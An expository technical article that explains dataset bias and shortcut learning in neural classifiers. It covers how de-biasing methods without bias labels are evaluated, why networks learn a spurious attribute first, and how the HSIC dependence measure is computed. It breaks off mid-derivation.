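# De-biasing neural classifiers without bias labels

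## Dataset bias, bias labels and how de-biasing is measured

De-biasing a neural classifier means training it to base its predictions on the property that defines each class, rather than on another property that happens to accompany the class in the training data. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) gives a medical example in which networks for recognising pneumonia relied on metal tokens in the chest X-rays of different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. It also lists names for the problem, including dataset bias, shortcut learning, group robustness and simplicity bias. Early methods needed a person to label the misleading property in every training sample, or at least to know what kind of property it was. Since about 2020, a line of research has tried to de-bias classifiers without these labels or this knowledge.

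### Waterbirds and the basic terms

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduces Waterbirds, a small dataset that gives a clear example of dataset bias. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land.

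The kind of bird is the *target attribute*, the property the classifier should recognise. The background is the *bias attribute*, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine whether a bird is a waterbird. Some papers call the target attribute the signal, core or intrinsic attribute, and the bias attribute the spurious attribute. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to tell them apart: changing the bias attribute should not change the label, as when a frog is shown in a desert instead of a swamp.

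A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses the bias attribute in place of the target attribute, such as classifying any bird in front of water as a waterbird. Samples that this rule classifies correctly are *bias-aligned*, and samples that it gets wrong, such as a duck in a bamboo forest, are *bias-conflicting*. A *group* is the set of samples that share the same label and bias attribute value. Waterbirds has four groups of very different sizes, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

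*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a dataset as biased if some attribute $a_b$ other than the label $y$ almost determines $y$, and if a classifier can learn a rule based on $a_b$. The first condition is written $H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0$, where the conditional entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the label remains once $a_b$ is known. The paper defines alignment through that rule, so a sample is aligned or conflicting only with respect to a particular shortcut. The same picture may fit the background rule and break another rule that nobody has thought of.

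### Why ordinary training accepts the shortcut

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training samples:

$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

This sum does not include the bias attribute and weights every sample equally. Suppose the task is to recognise ten digits, each digit is assigned its own colour, and 99% of the training images follow this pairing. A classifier that uses only the colour gets 99% of the training images right. Learning the shapes as well could raise its training accuracy by at most one percentage point.

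On a test set in which every digit appears equally often in every colour, a 3 has the colour associated with 3 in one case out of ten, so the same classifier scores 10%, the same as guessing. In general, a classifier that relies only on the shortcut has a training accuracy equal to the share of aligned examples, and scores $1/K$ on an unbiased test set with $K$ classes. For Waterbirds, which has two classes, these figures are 95% and 50%. A score of 50% looks much less alarming than 10%, although the defect is the same.

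Bahng and colleagues ran this experiment on coloured digits. They built one network with single-pixel filters, so that it could use colour but hardly any shape. At every strength of correlation they tried, it scored 100% on test data with the training bias and 10% on unbiased data. (A strict colour rule could score only 99% on the training images at the weakest correlation, so the biased test images probably held fewer exceptions.) An ordinary network also scored 100% on the biased test throughout. On the unbiased test, it scored 10.4% when 99.9% of the training images followed the pattern, and 89.1% when 99% did. How much an ordinary network relies on colour depends on how rare the exceptions are, and on how much easier the bias is to learn than the task.

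### Three kinds of test

Bahng and colleagues distinguish three situations by how the joint distribution of target attribute, bias attribute $B$ and label $Y$ changes between training and testing.

*In-distribution* testing uses test data with the same distribution as the training data, as when one dataset is split randomly into training and test parts. A shortcut that worked in training works equally well on this test data, so a high score is not evidence that the classifier avoids the shortcut.

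In *cross-domain* testing, the bias attribute takes values that did not appear in training. For example, the training images might show frogs and birds in the wild, while the test images show them indoors.

In *cross-bias* testing, the bias takes the same values in training and test, but their pairing with the labels changes. Training images show frogs in swamps and birds in the sky, while test images include frogs in the sky and birds in swamps. Formally, $B$ and $Y$ are dependent in training, and $p(B,Y)$ differs between training and test while $p(B)$ does not. Bahng and colleagues add the last condition to distinguish this case from the cross-domain one. In the cross-domain case, an indoor scene is unfamiliar to a classifier that relies on backgrounds, so its answer is hard to predict. In the cross-bias case, the same classifier has learned to associate swamps with frogs, so it systematically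 mistakes birds in swamps for frogs.

De-biasing research is mostly about cross-bias testing, which can be done cleanly with coloured digits but seldom with photographs. To test video classifiers that rely on scenery, for instance, Bahng and colleagues used clips of a mime artist performing the actions without scenery, which removes the cue but does not pair it with different actions.

### Three accuracies that one cannot compare

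*Unbiased accuracy* is accuracy on a test set in which the bias attribute and the label are independent. Nam and colleagues build such a set by including equally many samples of every combination. Where they cannot balance the test set, they compute the accuracy of each group and take the mean. *Bias-conflicting accuracy* leaves out the aligned samples. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the single group where the classifier does worst. With $A_g$ for the accuracy on group $g$, $\mathcal{G}$ for all groups and $\mathcal{C}$ for the conflicting ones:

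$$A_{\text{unbiased}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}A_g,\qquad A_{\text{conflicting}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{C}}A_g,\qquad A_{\text{worst}}=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}A_g$$

The same classifier can look excellent or poor depending on how its accuracy is measured. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy of a network trained by ERM on each Waterbirds group: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land.

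| Measure | How it combines the four groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | weights each group by its share of the training set | 97.3% |
| Unbiased accuracy | plain mean of all four | 85.4% |
| Bias-conflicting accuracy | mean of the two conflicting groups | 73.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | lowest of the four | 72.6% |

The first row needs explaining because the Waterbirds test set spreads each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds. When Sagawa and colleagues report an average, they reweight the groups to the training proportions, which makes it an in-distribution score. Later "average accuracy" figures on Waterbirds usually mean this reweighted average.

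The number of classes matters too. If each of $K$ classes has its own typical bias value, aligned samples make up $1/K$ of a balanced test set, and

$$A_{\text{unbiased}}=\tfrac{1}{K}A_{\text{aligned}}+\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)A_{\text{conflicting}}$$

In an unbiased test set with ten classes, bias-aligned samples have little effect on overall accuracy. Nam and colleagues report 50.3% unbiased and 44.8% bias-conflicting accuracy for an ordinary network on coloured digits with 99% alignment. With two classes, aligned samples make up half the test set, and the difference is larger. On BFFHQ, a dataset of faces with two age classes, *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports 73.5% unbiased and 48.8% bias-conflicting accuracy for an ordinary network. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and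 colleagues, 2021) had already excluded aligned faces from its BFFHQ test set because they inflate the score. *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks* (2024) also excludes them. BFFHQ results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the test set included aligned faces.

The choice of accuracy measure can change which method ranks higher. Nam and colleagues compared their own method, which uses no bias labels, with one that does, on the task of detecting heavy make-up in celebrity photographs where gender is the bias. Their method led on unbiased accuracy, 66.2% to 64.9%, but trailed on bias-conflicting accuracy, 45.5% to 50.2%. Results varied enough between runs that neither lead is secure.

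Worst-group accuracy suits datasets with few groups. Coloured digit datasets have a hundred groups with about a hundred test images each, so the lowest group accuracy is noisy. Papers on these datasets report unbiased accuracy instead.

### How much a person must know about the bias

Nam and colleagues sort de-biasing methods into three levels of supervision. At the highest level, every training sample has a *bias label*, an annotation that gives the value of its bias attribute. At the middle level, the developer knows only the type of bias, such as texture bias, and designs the network or the training data accordingly. At the lowest level, the developer has no bias labels and doesn't know the type of bias.

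Even the lowest level involves some knowledge of the bias. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the bias is easier to learn than the task. Liu and colleagues use no bias labels for training, but they tune their method on a small validation set that has them.

The standard method at the fullest level is *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues replace the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

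$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the ERM average from above, taken only over the training samples in group $g$. The test distribution is assumed to be some unknown mixture of the groups. Since the expected loss is linear in the mixture weights, the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group, so minimizing the worst single-group loss guards against every mixture. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each gradient step by the weight of the sample's group. It requires the group of every training sample, but not of test samples.

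The group DRO objective alone is not enough, because a large network can fit all its training data. Every group's training loss is then near zero, so minimizing the largest one has almost no effect. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues got the same worst-group accuracy of 41.1% from ERM and group DRO under standard settings. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the weights, ERM got 37.8% and group DRO got 86.7%. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ERM, but its average accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

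Liu and colleagues treat group DRO as an upper bound on the performance of methods that train without bias labels. This is reasonable for worst-group accuracy, which group DRO optimises, but such methods can exceed it on other measures. On coloured digits with 99% alignment, Nam and colleagues report 71.3% unbiased accuracy for group DRO and 74.0% for their own method.

Labels for group DRO cost money even in easy cases. Liu and colleagues point out that finding the groups in a collection of online comments requires someone to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Annotators also have to understand the bias, so somebody must already have discovered it. Approximate labels can still help. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with a label for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the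 original groups.

Some biases, though, cannot be labelled even with unlimited money. Image classifiers, for example, often rely on local texture where a person would rely on shape. Bahng and colleagues explain that labelling texture would require listing all possible textures or finding a numerical scale for them. Collecting images with unusual textures is expensive, and separating texture from shape within an image is an unsolved problem. To measure texture bias, they clustered images automatically by texture and used the clusters as substitute labels.

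### The datasets

Three datasets are synthetic, so their makers control the bias exactly. *Colored MNIST* consists of handwritten digits in ten colours, with one typical colour per digit, and usually contains 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% conflicting samples. *Biased MNIST*, by Bahng and colleagues, has coloured backgrounds behind the digits and contains between 0.1% and 1% conflicting samples. The two are easy to confuse but not interchangeable. At 1% conflicting samples, an ordinary network scored 50.3% on unbiased digits in experiments by Nam and colleagues and 89.1% in those by Bahng and colleagues, who used a different colouring and a different type of network. *Corrupted CIFAR-10* consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with each kind paired with a type of image damage such as snow, fog or JPEG compression.

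*BFFHQ* contains real portraits, with age as the target and gender as the bias. Most of the women are between 10 and 29, and most of the men are between 40 and 59. *BiaSwap* (2021) reports that the dataset has 19,200 training images and 2,000 unbiased evaluation images. At the usual 0.5% of conflicting samples, 96 of the training images show young men or older women.

*BAR* (biased action recognition) has 1,941 training photographs of six actions in their typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall or pole vaulting against the sky. Its 654 evaluation photographs show the same actions in other places, which may be typical of another action or entirely new, so BAR mixes cross-bias with cross-domain testing. Nam and colleagues, who made the dataset, had crowd workers sort the images by place.

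Papers usually report worst-group accuracy on the remaining datasets, which include Waterbirds, *CelebA*, *MultiNLI* and *CivilComments*. In *CelebA*, the usual task is to recognise blond hair, and the bias is gender. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. In *MultiNLI*, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The bias is the presence of words such as "never" or "nobody", which are associated with contradictions. In *CivilComments*, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the bias is the mention of any of eight demographic identities. Its sixteen groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, and group DRO in its usual form cannot handle overlapping groups. Liu and colleagues instead trained group DRO on four coarser groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it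 mentions any of the identities.

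## Why networks learn the bias before the task

A correlation between the bias attribute and the label is not enough to produce a shortcut. Nam and colleagues showed this by training one network to name the digit and another to name the colour, using coloured digits with 99% alignment. The pairing between digit and colour is equally strong in both directions, so if correlation alone caused shortcuts, both networks should have learned one. They repeated the swap on two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, which use different sets of image corruptions. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images.

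| Dataset | Target | Bias | After biased training | After unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colored MNIST | colour | digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | object | damage | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | damage | object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 2 | object | damage | 21.07% | 79.65% |
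| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 2 | damage | object | 98.64% | 99.80% |

When colour and digit are correlated in the training data, digit recognition suffers badly but colour recognition does not. Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if training on the biased data gives lower accuracy on an unbiased test set than training on unbiased data, and *benign* otherwise. The definition sets no minimum drop, so a strict reading would make the cases where damage recognition falls by about one point malignant, though the paper counts them as benign.

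Their explanation is that a bias becomes malignant when it is easier to learn than the target. So far this is close to circular, because the only evidence that colour is easier to learn than shape is that the network used colour. The order in which a network learns the two attributes gives a more independent check.

### What the loss curves look like

An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3 on every image. When the bias is malignant, the loss on aligned samples drops quickly to near zero. The loss on conflicting samples rises at first, and starts to fall only once the aligned samples are almost perfectly fitted. It rises as expected if the network is learning the colour rule. If a 7 has the colour that usually goes with 3, the network assigns more and more probability to 3. When the probability of the correct answer has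 fallen to 0.1%, the loss on that image is 6.9, three times its value before training.

With a benign bias, Nam and colleagues found the two curves almost indistinguishable.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a two-class version of this pattern. Guessing between two classes gives a loss of $\log 2$. If the bias is sufficiently stronger than the target, then for a period at the start of training the expected loss is below $\log 2$ for every aligned sample and above it for every conflicting one. They also trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and recorded its outputs for landbirds on land when given the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird, so the network learned the bias first on photographs too,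 at least on composite ones.

### How the shortcut starves the target attribute

A network that learns colour first could still learn shape afterwards. The reason it often fails to do so lies in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For two classes coded as $y=\pm1$ and a network output $f_\theta(x)$, the gradient step for sample $i$ is proportional to

$$-\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta}=(1-p_i)\,\frac{\partial\,\big(y_i f_\theta(x_i)\big)}{\partial \theta}$$

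where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A sample that the network already classifies with confidence contributes almost nothing.

Suppose 99 of 100 training samples are aligned, and the target attribute identifies the class in all 100. Before training, every $p_i$ is 0.5, so the factors $1-p_i$ add up to 50. Once the network has learned the shortcut and gives the shortcut's answer 99% probability, the factor is 0.01 for each aligned sample and 0.99 for the conflicting one, for a total of 1.98. The pressure to learn the target attribute has fallen by 96%, although the network has not begun to use it, and half of the remaining pressure comes from the conflicting sample.

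*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this effect, originally for frequent features that slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) turned it into a theorem. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of two features in the training data, with $s_1>s_2$, and let $z_2^*$ be the trained network's response to the weaker one. Then

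$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)}<0$$

Making the strong feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the weak one, even though the weak one has not changed. The proof covers two classes, two weakly coupled features and very wide networks whose output is approximately linear in their parameters (the *neural tangent kernel* regime). A "feature" here is a direction from a matrix decomposition, and it may not match an attribute a person would name, such as colour.

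A small experiment in the same paper shows the effect without these assumptions. Two classes of points lie in a plane, where only a curved boundary can separate them, and a network with 500 hidden units learns that boundary. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap that a straight line can pass through. The network then learns to separate the classes using only the horizontal axis, and its boundary runs very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

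If confident predictions cause the starvation, limiting confidence should relieve it. The paper tests this with *spectral decoupling*, which replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the outputs, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat y\rVert^2$. On a two-class version of coloured digits, where the link between colour and label is reversed at test time, ordinary training scored 23.7% and spectral decoupling 68.4%. A network trained on greyscale digits scored 73.0%. When the experimenters removed the digits, leaving only colour, both colour-trained networks scored 9.4%, so the network trained with the penalty had still learned colour. The penalty had made it less confident about colour, which allowed shape to override colour in its predictions.

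This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the penalty as a remedy. The dataset has 25% label noise, so shape predicts the training label only 75% of the time, while colour predicts it 80% or 90% of the time. Colour is therefore both easier to learn and more predictive than shape. The experimenters also acknowledge that they tuned every method on the test environment. On CelebA, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, but it needed four settings, tuned separately for each class.

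### Simplicity bias

Starvation explains why a second attribute stays unlearned after the network has learned a first one. Work on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient training to find simple rules, addresses which attribute the network learns first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A feature that separates the classes with one straight cut is simpler than one in which the classes alternate in five slabs, which takes four cuts.

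They then built data in which a simple and a complex feature both predict the label perfectly. In the image version, each picture has a handwritten digit placed above a small photograph. Pictures in one class always pair a zero with a car, and pictures in the other always pair a one with a truck. To test which half a trained network used, they shuffled one half across the test images so that it no longer predicted the label. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the digits but was essentially unchanged when they shuffled the photographs.

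This result is more extreme than the behaviour of networks on coloured digits, partly because the data contain two perfect predictors. No samples conflict with the simple rule, so the training loss never penalises it. In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could reach at most 95% accuracy, while the complex features still allowed 100%. Even then, the networks relied on the simple feature alone. Neither ensembles of networks nor adversarial training, which trains on deliberately disturbed inputs, solved the problem.

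Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same holds for ordinary image datasets. Their measure of simplicity works because they designed the features, but nobody can count the straight pieces needed to tell a waterbird from a landbird. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of earlier evidence, which relies on semi-synthetic images because the field had no general definition of a feature. They define the term and establish the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

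### Memorising the exceptions

In the example of 100 samples, the conflicting sample still supplied half of the gradient. That could eventually teach the network the target attribute if the network had no other way to fit the sample, but a large network can simply memorise the sample.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues isolate this step with a linear classifier in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024). Each input contains a number that depends on the label, a number that depends on the bias attribute, and a long vector of random noise that differs from sample to sample. In photographs of cows and camels, these would correspond to the animal, the grass or sand behind it, and incidental pixels. The bias attribute agrees with the label in 90% of training samples, and its number is five times larger than the label's, so the classifier learns it faster.

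When trained without the noise, the classifier first used the bias and got nearly all the aligned samples right. It then had to shift its weight to the target to fit the rest, and it ended up classifying conflicting test samples correctly. When trained with the noise, it also used the bias first, but it then fitted each exception by adding weight along that sample's noise vector. In high dimensions the noise vectors of different samples are almost perpendicular, so correcting one sample this way hardly affects the others. The training loss went to zero, and training no longer pushed the classifier to learn the target.

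The accompanying theorem applies in the limit of many samples and vanishing weight decay, where training accuracy is perfect with or without noise. On new samples, with probability approaching 1, the classifier without noise predicts the label, while the classifier with noise predicts the *bias attribute* if the bias is strong compared with the noise.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces deep networks' memorisation of minority-group training examples to a small set of neurons. These neurons strongly affect accuracy on those examples but have little effect on the majority, and what they store does not generalise to new minority examples.

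Wang, Sun and colleagues, in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, followed the same failure over a long training run. They measured how closely the network approached *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears when a network trains on balanced data well past zero error. The internal features of each class shrink towards a single point, the points of the different classes spread out at equal angles, and the classifier's weights line up with them. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% conflicting samples, the network moved quickly towards this pattern for about 60 epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy on aligned samples climbed. Progress towards the pattern then stalled, and over the rest of the 500 epochs the loss on conflicting training samples went to zero while accuracy on conflicting test images stayed low.

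Wang and colleagues conclude that in the late phase the network only overfits the exceptions, and that a feature space built around the bias is hard to rebuild with so few exceptions. The first conclusion follows from the curves. The second is plausible, but the curves would look much the same if the network could reorganise its features and had no gradient left to drive the change. Their remedy, ETF-Debias, gives the network a ready-made shortcut feature during training so that it does not need to learn one, but it requires the bias attribute of every training sample.

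Memorisation makes it harder to find conflicting samples without bias labels. The training loss separates them from aligned samples early on, but by the end of training it is near zero for both. Methods that use the loss to find conflicting samples therefore have to measure it early, limit the network's capacity to memorise, or measure it on samples the network has not trained on. Bayat and colleagues use held-out predictions.

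### Does depth decide which attribute a network learns?

In *DeNetDM*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) argue that deeper networks favour the bias attribute, while shallower ones retain more of the target. They use this difference to separate the two without bias labels.

The theory works with *rank*, roughly the number of independent dimensions needed to represent something. Colour needs few dimensions and digit shape needs many. One theorem states that the aligned part of a dataset has at most the rank of the conflicting part, because the bias attribute hardly varies within a class of aligned samples. It assumes that the target attribute has the same distribution in both parts, that bias and target occupy perpendicular subspaces, and that there are no other attributes. The other theorem bounds the probability $\pi_i(d)$ that an attribute of rank $r_i$ survives to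 layer $d$:

$$\pi_i(d)=\mathcal{O}\big(\rho_d\, r_i^{-d}\big)$$

Here $\rho_d$ is the effective rank of the network's representation at that layer. The bound shrinks faster with depth for higher-rank attributes, so a deep layer with limited capacity should keep information about colour and lose information about shape.

This theorem assumes that all the attributes are equally informative about the label. In a biased dataset they are not, because colour does not predict the label on the conflicting samples. The proof also contradicts itself, since an attribute's chance of survival rises with its rank according to one step and falls with its rank according to the next. The case for DeNetDM therefore rests on its experiments.

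The first of these studies measures *decodability*, how accurately a simple linear classifier can read an attribute from a network's last hidden layer. In untrained networks with three, four and five layers, colour and digit shape were both harder to decode from deeper networks, and decodability fell faster for shape than for colour. Early in training, colour became easy to decode at every depth tested, while shape was easier to decode from the three-layer network than from the five-layer one.

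The method trains in two stages:

1. A deep branch and a shallow branch process the same image. The method adds their features and passes the sum to a shared classifier, so that only the combined prediction has to be right. The deep branch picks up the bias, which leaves the shallow branch to account for what the bias cannot explain.
2. The shallow branch may be too small for a hard task, so the method freezes both branches and trains a third network of the desired size. This network learns alongside the frozen deep branch, which already supplies the bias, and also learns to imitate the shallow branch's predictions.

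On coloured digits with 1% conflicting samples, the first stage separated the bias from the task almost completely. The five-layer branch scored 99.9% on aligned test images and 1.9% on conflicting ones, while the three-layer branch scored 88.3% and 83.2%. When both branches had five layers, the outcome depended on the random starting weights, and one branch's accuracy on conflicting images had a standard deviation of 22 points. Changing the number of parameters in each branch did not change which one learned the bias, which suggests that the cause is depth rather than size.

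After the second stage, DeNetDM reached 85.2% unbiased accuracy on these digits and 44.2% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, against 50.3% and 25.8% for ordinary training.

Other results from the paper fit the theory less well. After 200 training steps on Corrupted CIFAR-10, the object was decodable with 24.3% accuracy from a ResNet with 32 layers, but only 18.7% from one with 8 and 12.9% from one with 50. On coloured digits, branches of six and seven layers separated the attributes better than branches of six and eight, although the theory favours the larger gap. The two depths therefore have to be tuned, and Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues tuned them on a small validation set with bias labels. They also expect the method to struggle when a dataset has several biases.

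### When the bias is not easier

Most methods that work without bias labels depend on the bias being easier to learn than the target. Fazla and Hashemi state a condition for this. With $\beta^s$ for the strength of the bias feature, $\beta^c$ for the strength of the target feature and $\alpha$ for the share of aligned samples, the early loss separates the two kinds of sample if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

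The factor $2\alpha-1$ is the share of aligned samples minus the share of conflicting ones. At 95% alignment, as in Waterbirds, the bias needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the target, but at 60% it has to be five times as strong. The premise can therefore fail if the bias is subtle, the target is easy, or the correlation is weak. The theorem applies to a simplified data model in the neural tangent kernel regime, and it leaves "strength" unknown, so nobody can check the condition on a new dataset before training.

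Nam and colleagues suggest that a bias is benign if the network doesn't learn it before the task, but their evidence comes from three datasets in which one attribute is far easier to learn than the other. When the two are similarly difficult, a network might use both and lose some accuracy on samples where they conflict, without the clear gap in early loss that would identify those samples.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the most detailed recent analysis. The target in its model is the exclusive-or of two binary inputs, which no straight boundary can separate, and the bias is a third input that usually equals the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar study a two-layer network without simplifying the training algorithm. The network's response to the bias grows exponentially fast at first. Growth then slows as the network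 fits the aligned samples with a wide margin, and the response to the target remains suppressed. At a point in training when the network would have learned the exclusive-or without the bias, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned samples and 0% on conflicting ones.

Each training step in this model uses fresh samples, so the network has nothing to memorise, yet it still relies on the shortcut. Bayat and colleagues attribute poor generalisation to the combination of a spurious correlation with memorisation. The newer result shows that starvation alone can be enough within a limited training time, provided the share of conflicting samples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When that share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network keeps the shortcut but eventually learns the target too, in a separate set of neurons. This agrees with the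 noise-free case of Bayat and colleagues, where the network also learns the target in the end.

All of this concerns biases that a network learns early. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) limits its main analysis to shortcuts that typically emerge in the first stages of training, and treats them as one class among others. A bias that a network learns slowly would not show up in the early loss.

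Slow learning is also not reliable evidence of bias. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, only because those groups are more complex for the network to learn. Nam and colleagues themselves compare their loss curves with those of networks trained on partly wrong labels, which fit the correct labels before the wrong ones. A high early loss may therefore come from a waterbird on land, an unusually difficult bird or a mislabelled photograph, and ease of learning is not enough in general to distinguish them.

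## HSIC: measuring and penalising dependence on a known bias

If the bias is known and labelled in every training sample, the developer doesn't need to infer it from what the network learns first. They can add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the statistical dependence between the network's output and the bias attribute. The measure of dependence must be differentiable, handle high-dimensional features and work on small batches. A common choice is the *Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005).

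### From similarities to dependence

HSIC starts from a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two values are. For colour labels, the kernel can be 1 if two colours are equal and 0 if they differ. For network features, which are vectors, the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel $k(u,u')=\exp(-\lVert u-u'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. It is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$.

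A batch of $m$ samples gives two $m\times m$ matrices. $K$ contains the similarity between the network's features for every pair of samples, and $L$ contains the similarity between their bias labels. If the bias is colour and the features depend on it, images of the same colour tend to have similar features, so $K$ and $L$ have large entries in the same places.

To compare the matrices fairly, one first centres them with $H=I-\frac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The product $HKH$ subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole matrix. A positive entry now marks a pair that is more alike than usual. The simplest estimate of HSIC multiplies the two centred matrices entry by entry and adds up the products:

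$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}_b=\frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

Some papers divide by $m^2$ instead, which makes little difference in large batches.

Take four samples with colours (0, 0, 1, 1) and the kernel that is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise. Every row of the similarity matrix has mean ½, so centring subtracts ½ from each entry:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad HLH=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

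A feature equal to the colour has the same centred matrix, so all sixteen products are ¼, their sum is 4, and the estimate is 4/9. The feature (0, 1, 0, 1) takes both values equally often within each colour. Its centred matrix has the same sign as the colour matrix in eight places and the opposite sign in the other eight, so the products cancel and the estimate is 0. The feature (1, 1, 0, 0) swaps the colour's two values, and its estimate is still 4/9 because HSIC depends only on which samples are alike.

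### When zero means independence

Ordinary correlation is simpler to compute than HSIC, but it can be zero for variables that are closely related. Suppose images are dark, medium or bright, coded as −1, 0 and 1 and equally common, and a feature measures the distance from medium brightness, so it is 1 for dark and bright images and 0 for medium ones. Brightness completely determines the feature, yet their correlation is zero. HSIC, using a kernel that is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, is 4/27, or about 0.15.

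The reason lies in the formal definition. A kernel is equivalent to transforming each value into a longer, possibly infinite, list of numbers and taking the inner product of two such lists. If $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the transformations for the variables $U$ and $V$, with means $\mu_U$ and $\mu_V$, then

$$\text{HSIC}(U,V)=\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(U)-\mu_U)\otimes(\psi(V)-\mu_V)\big]\big\rVert_{\text{HS}}^2$$

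This is the sum of the squared covariances between every transformed coordinate of $U$ and every transformed coordinate of $V$. If the transformations are rich enough, any dependence produces a nonzero covariance between at least one pair of them. Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, restate the 2005 paper's theorem that, on compact domains with *universal* kernels such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero if and only if the variables are independent. A linear kernel doesn't transform the variables, so it detects only ordinary covariance.

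Mutual information, another measure of dependence, is also zero only under independence, but computing it requires estimating probability densities, which is difficult for high-dimensional continuous features. HSIC can be computed from the two similarity matrices alone.

### What a batch can reveal

The theorem concerns the true distribution, but training uses batches. The simple estimate above is *biased* in the statistical sense (unrelated to dataset bias), meaning that its average over many batches differs from the true value. In *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues show that for independent variables this average is positive and shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. It also grows with the spread of the features, so a network can lower the penalty a little by making all its features more alike, even if they are independent of the dataset bias.

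Song and colleagues give an estimator without this error. It sets the diagonals of $K$ and $L$ to zero, since a sample's similarity to itself carries no information about dependence. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the resulting matrices,

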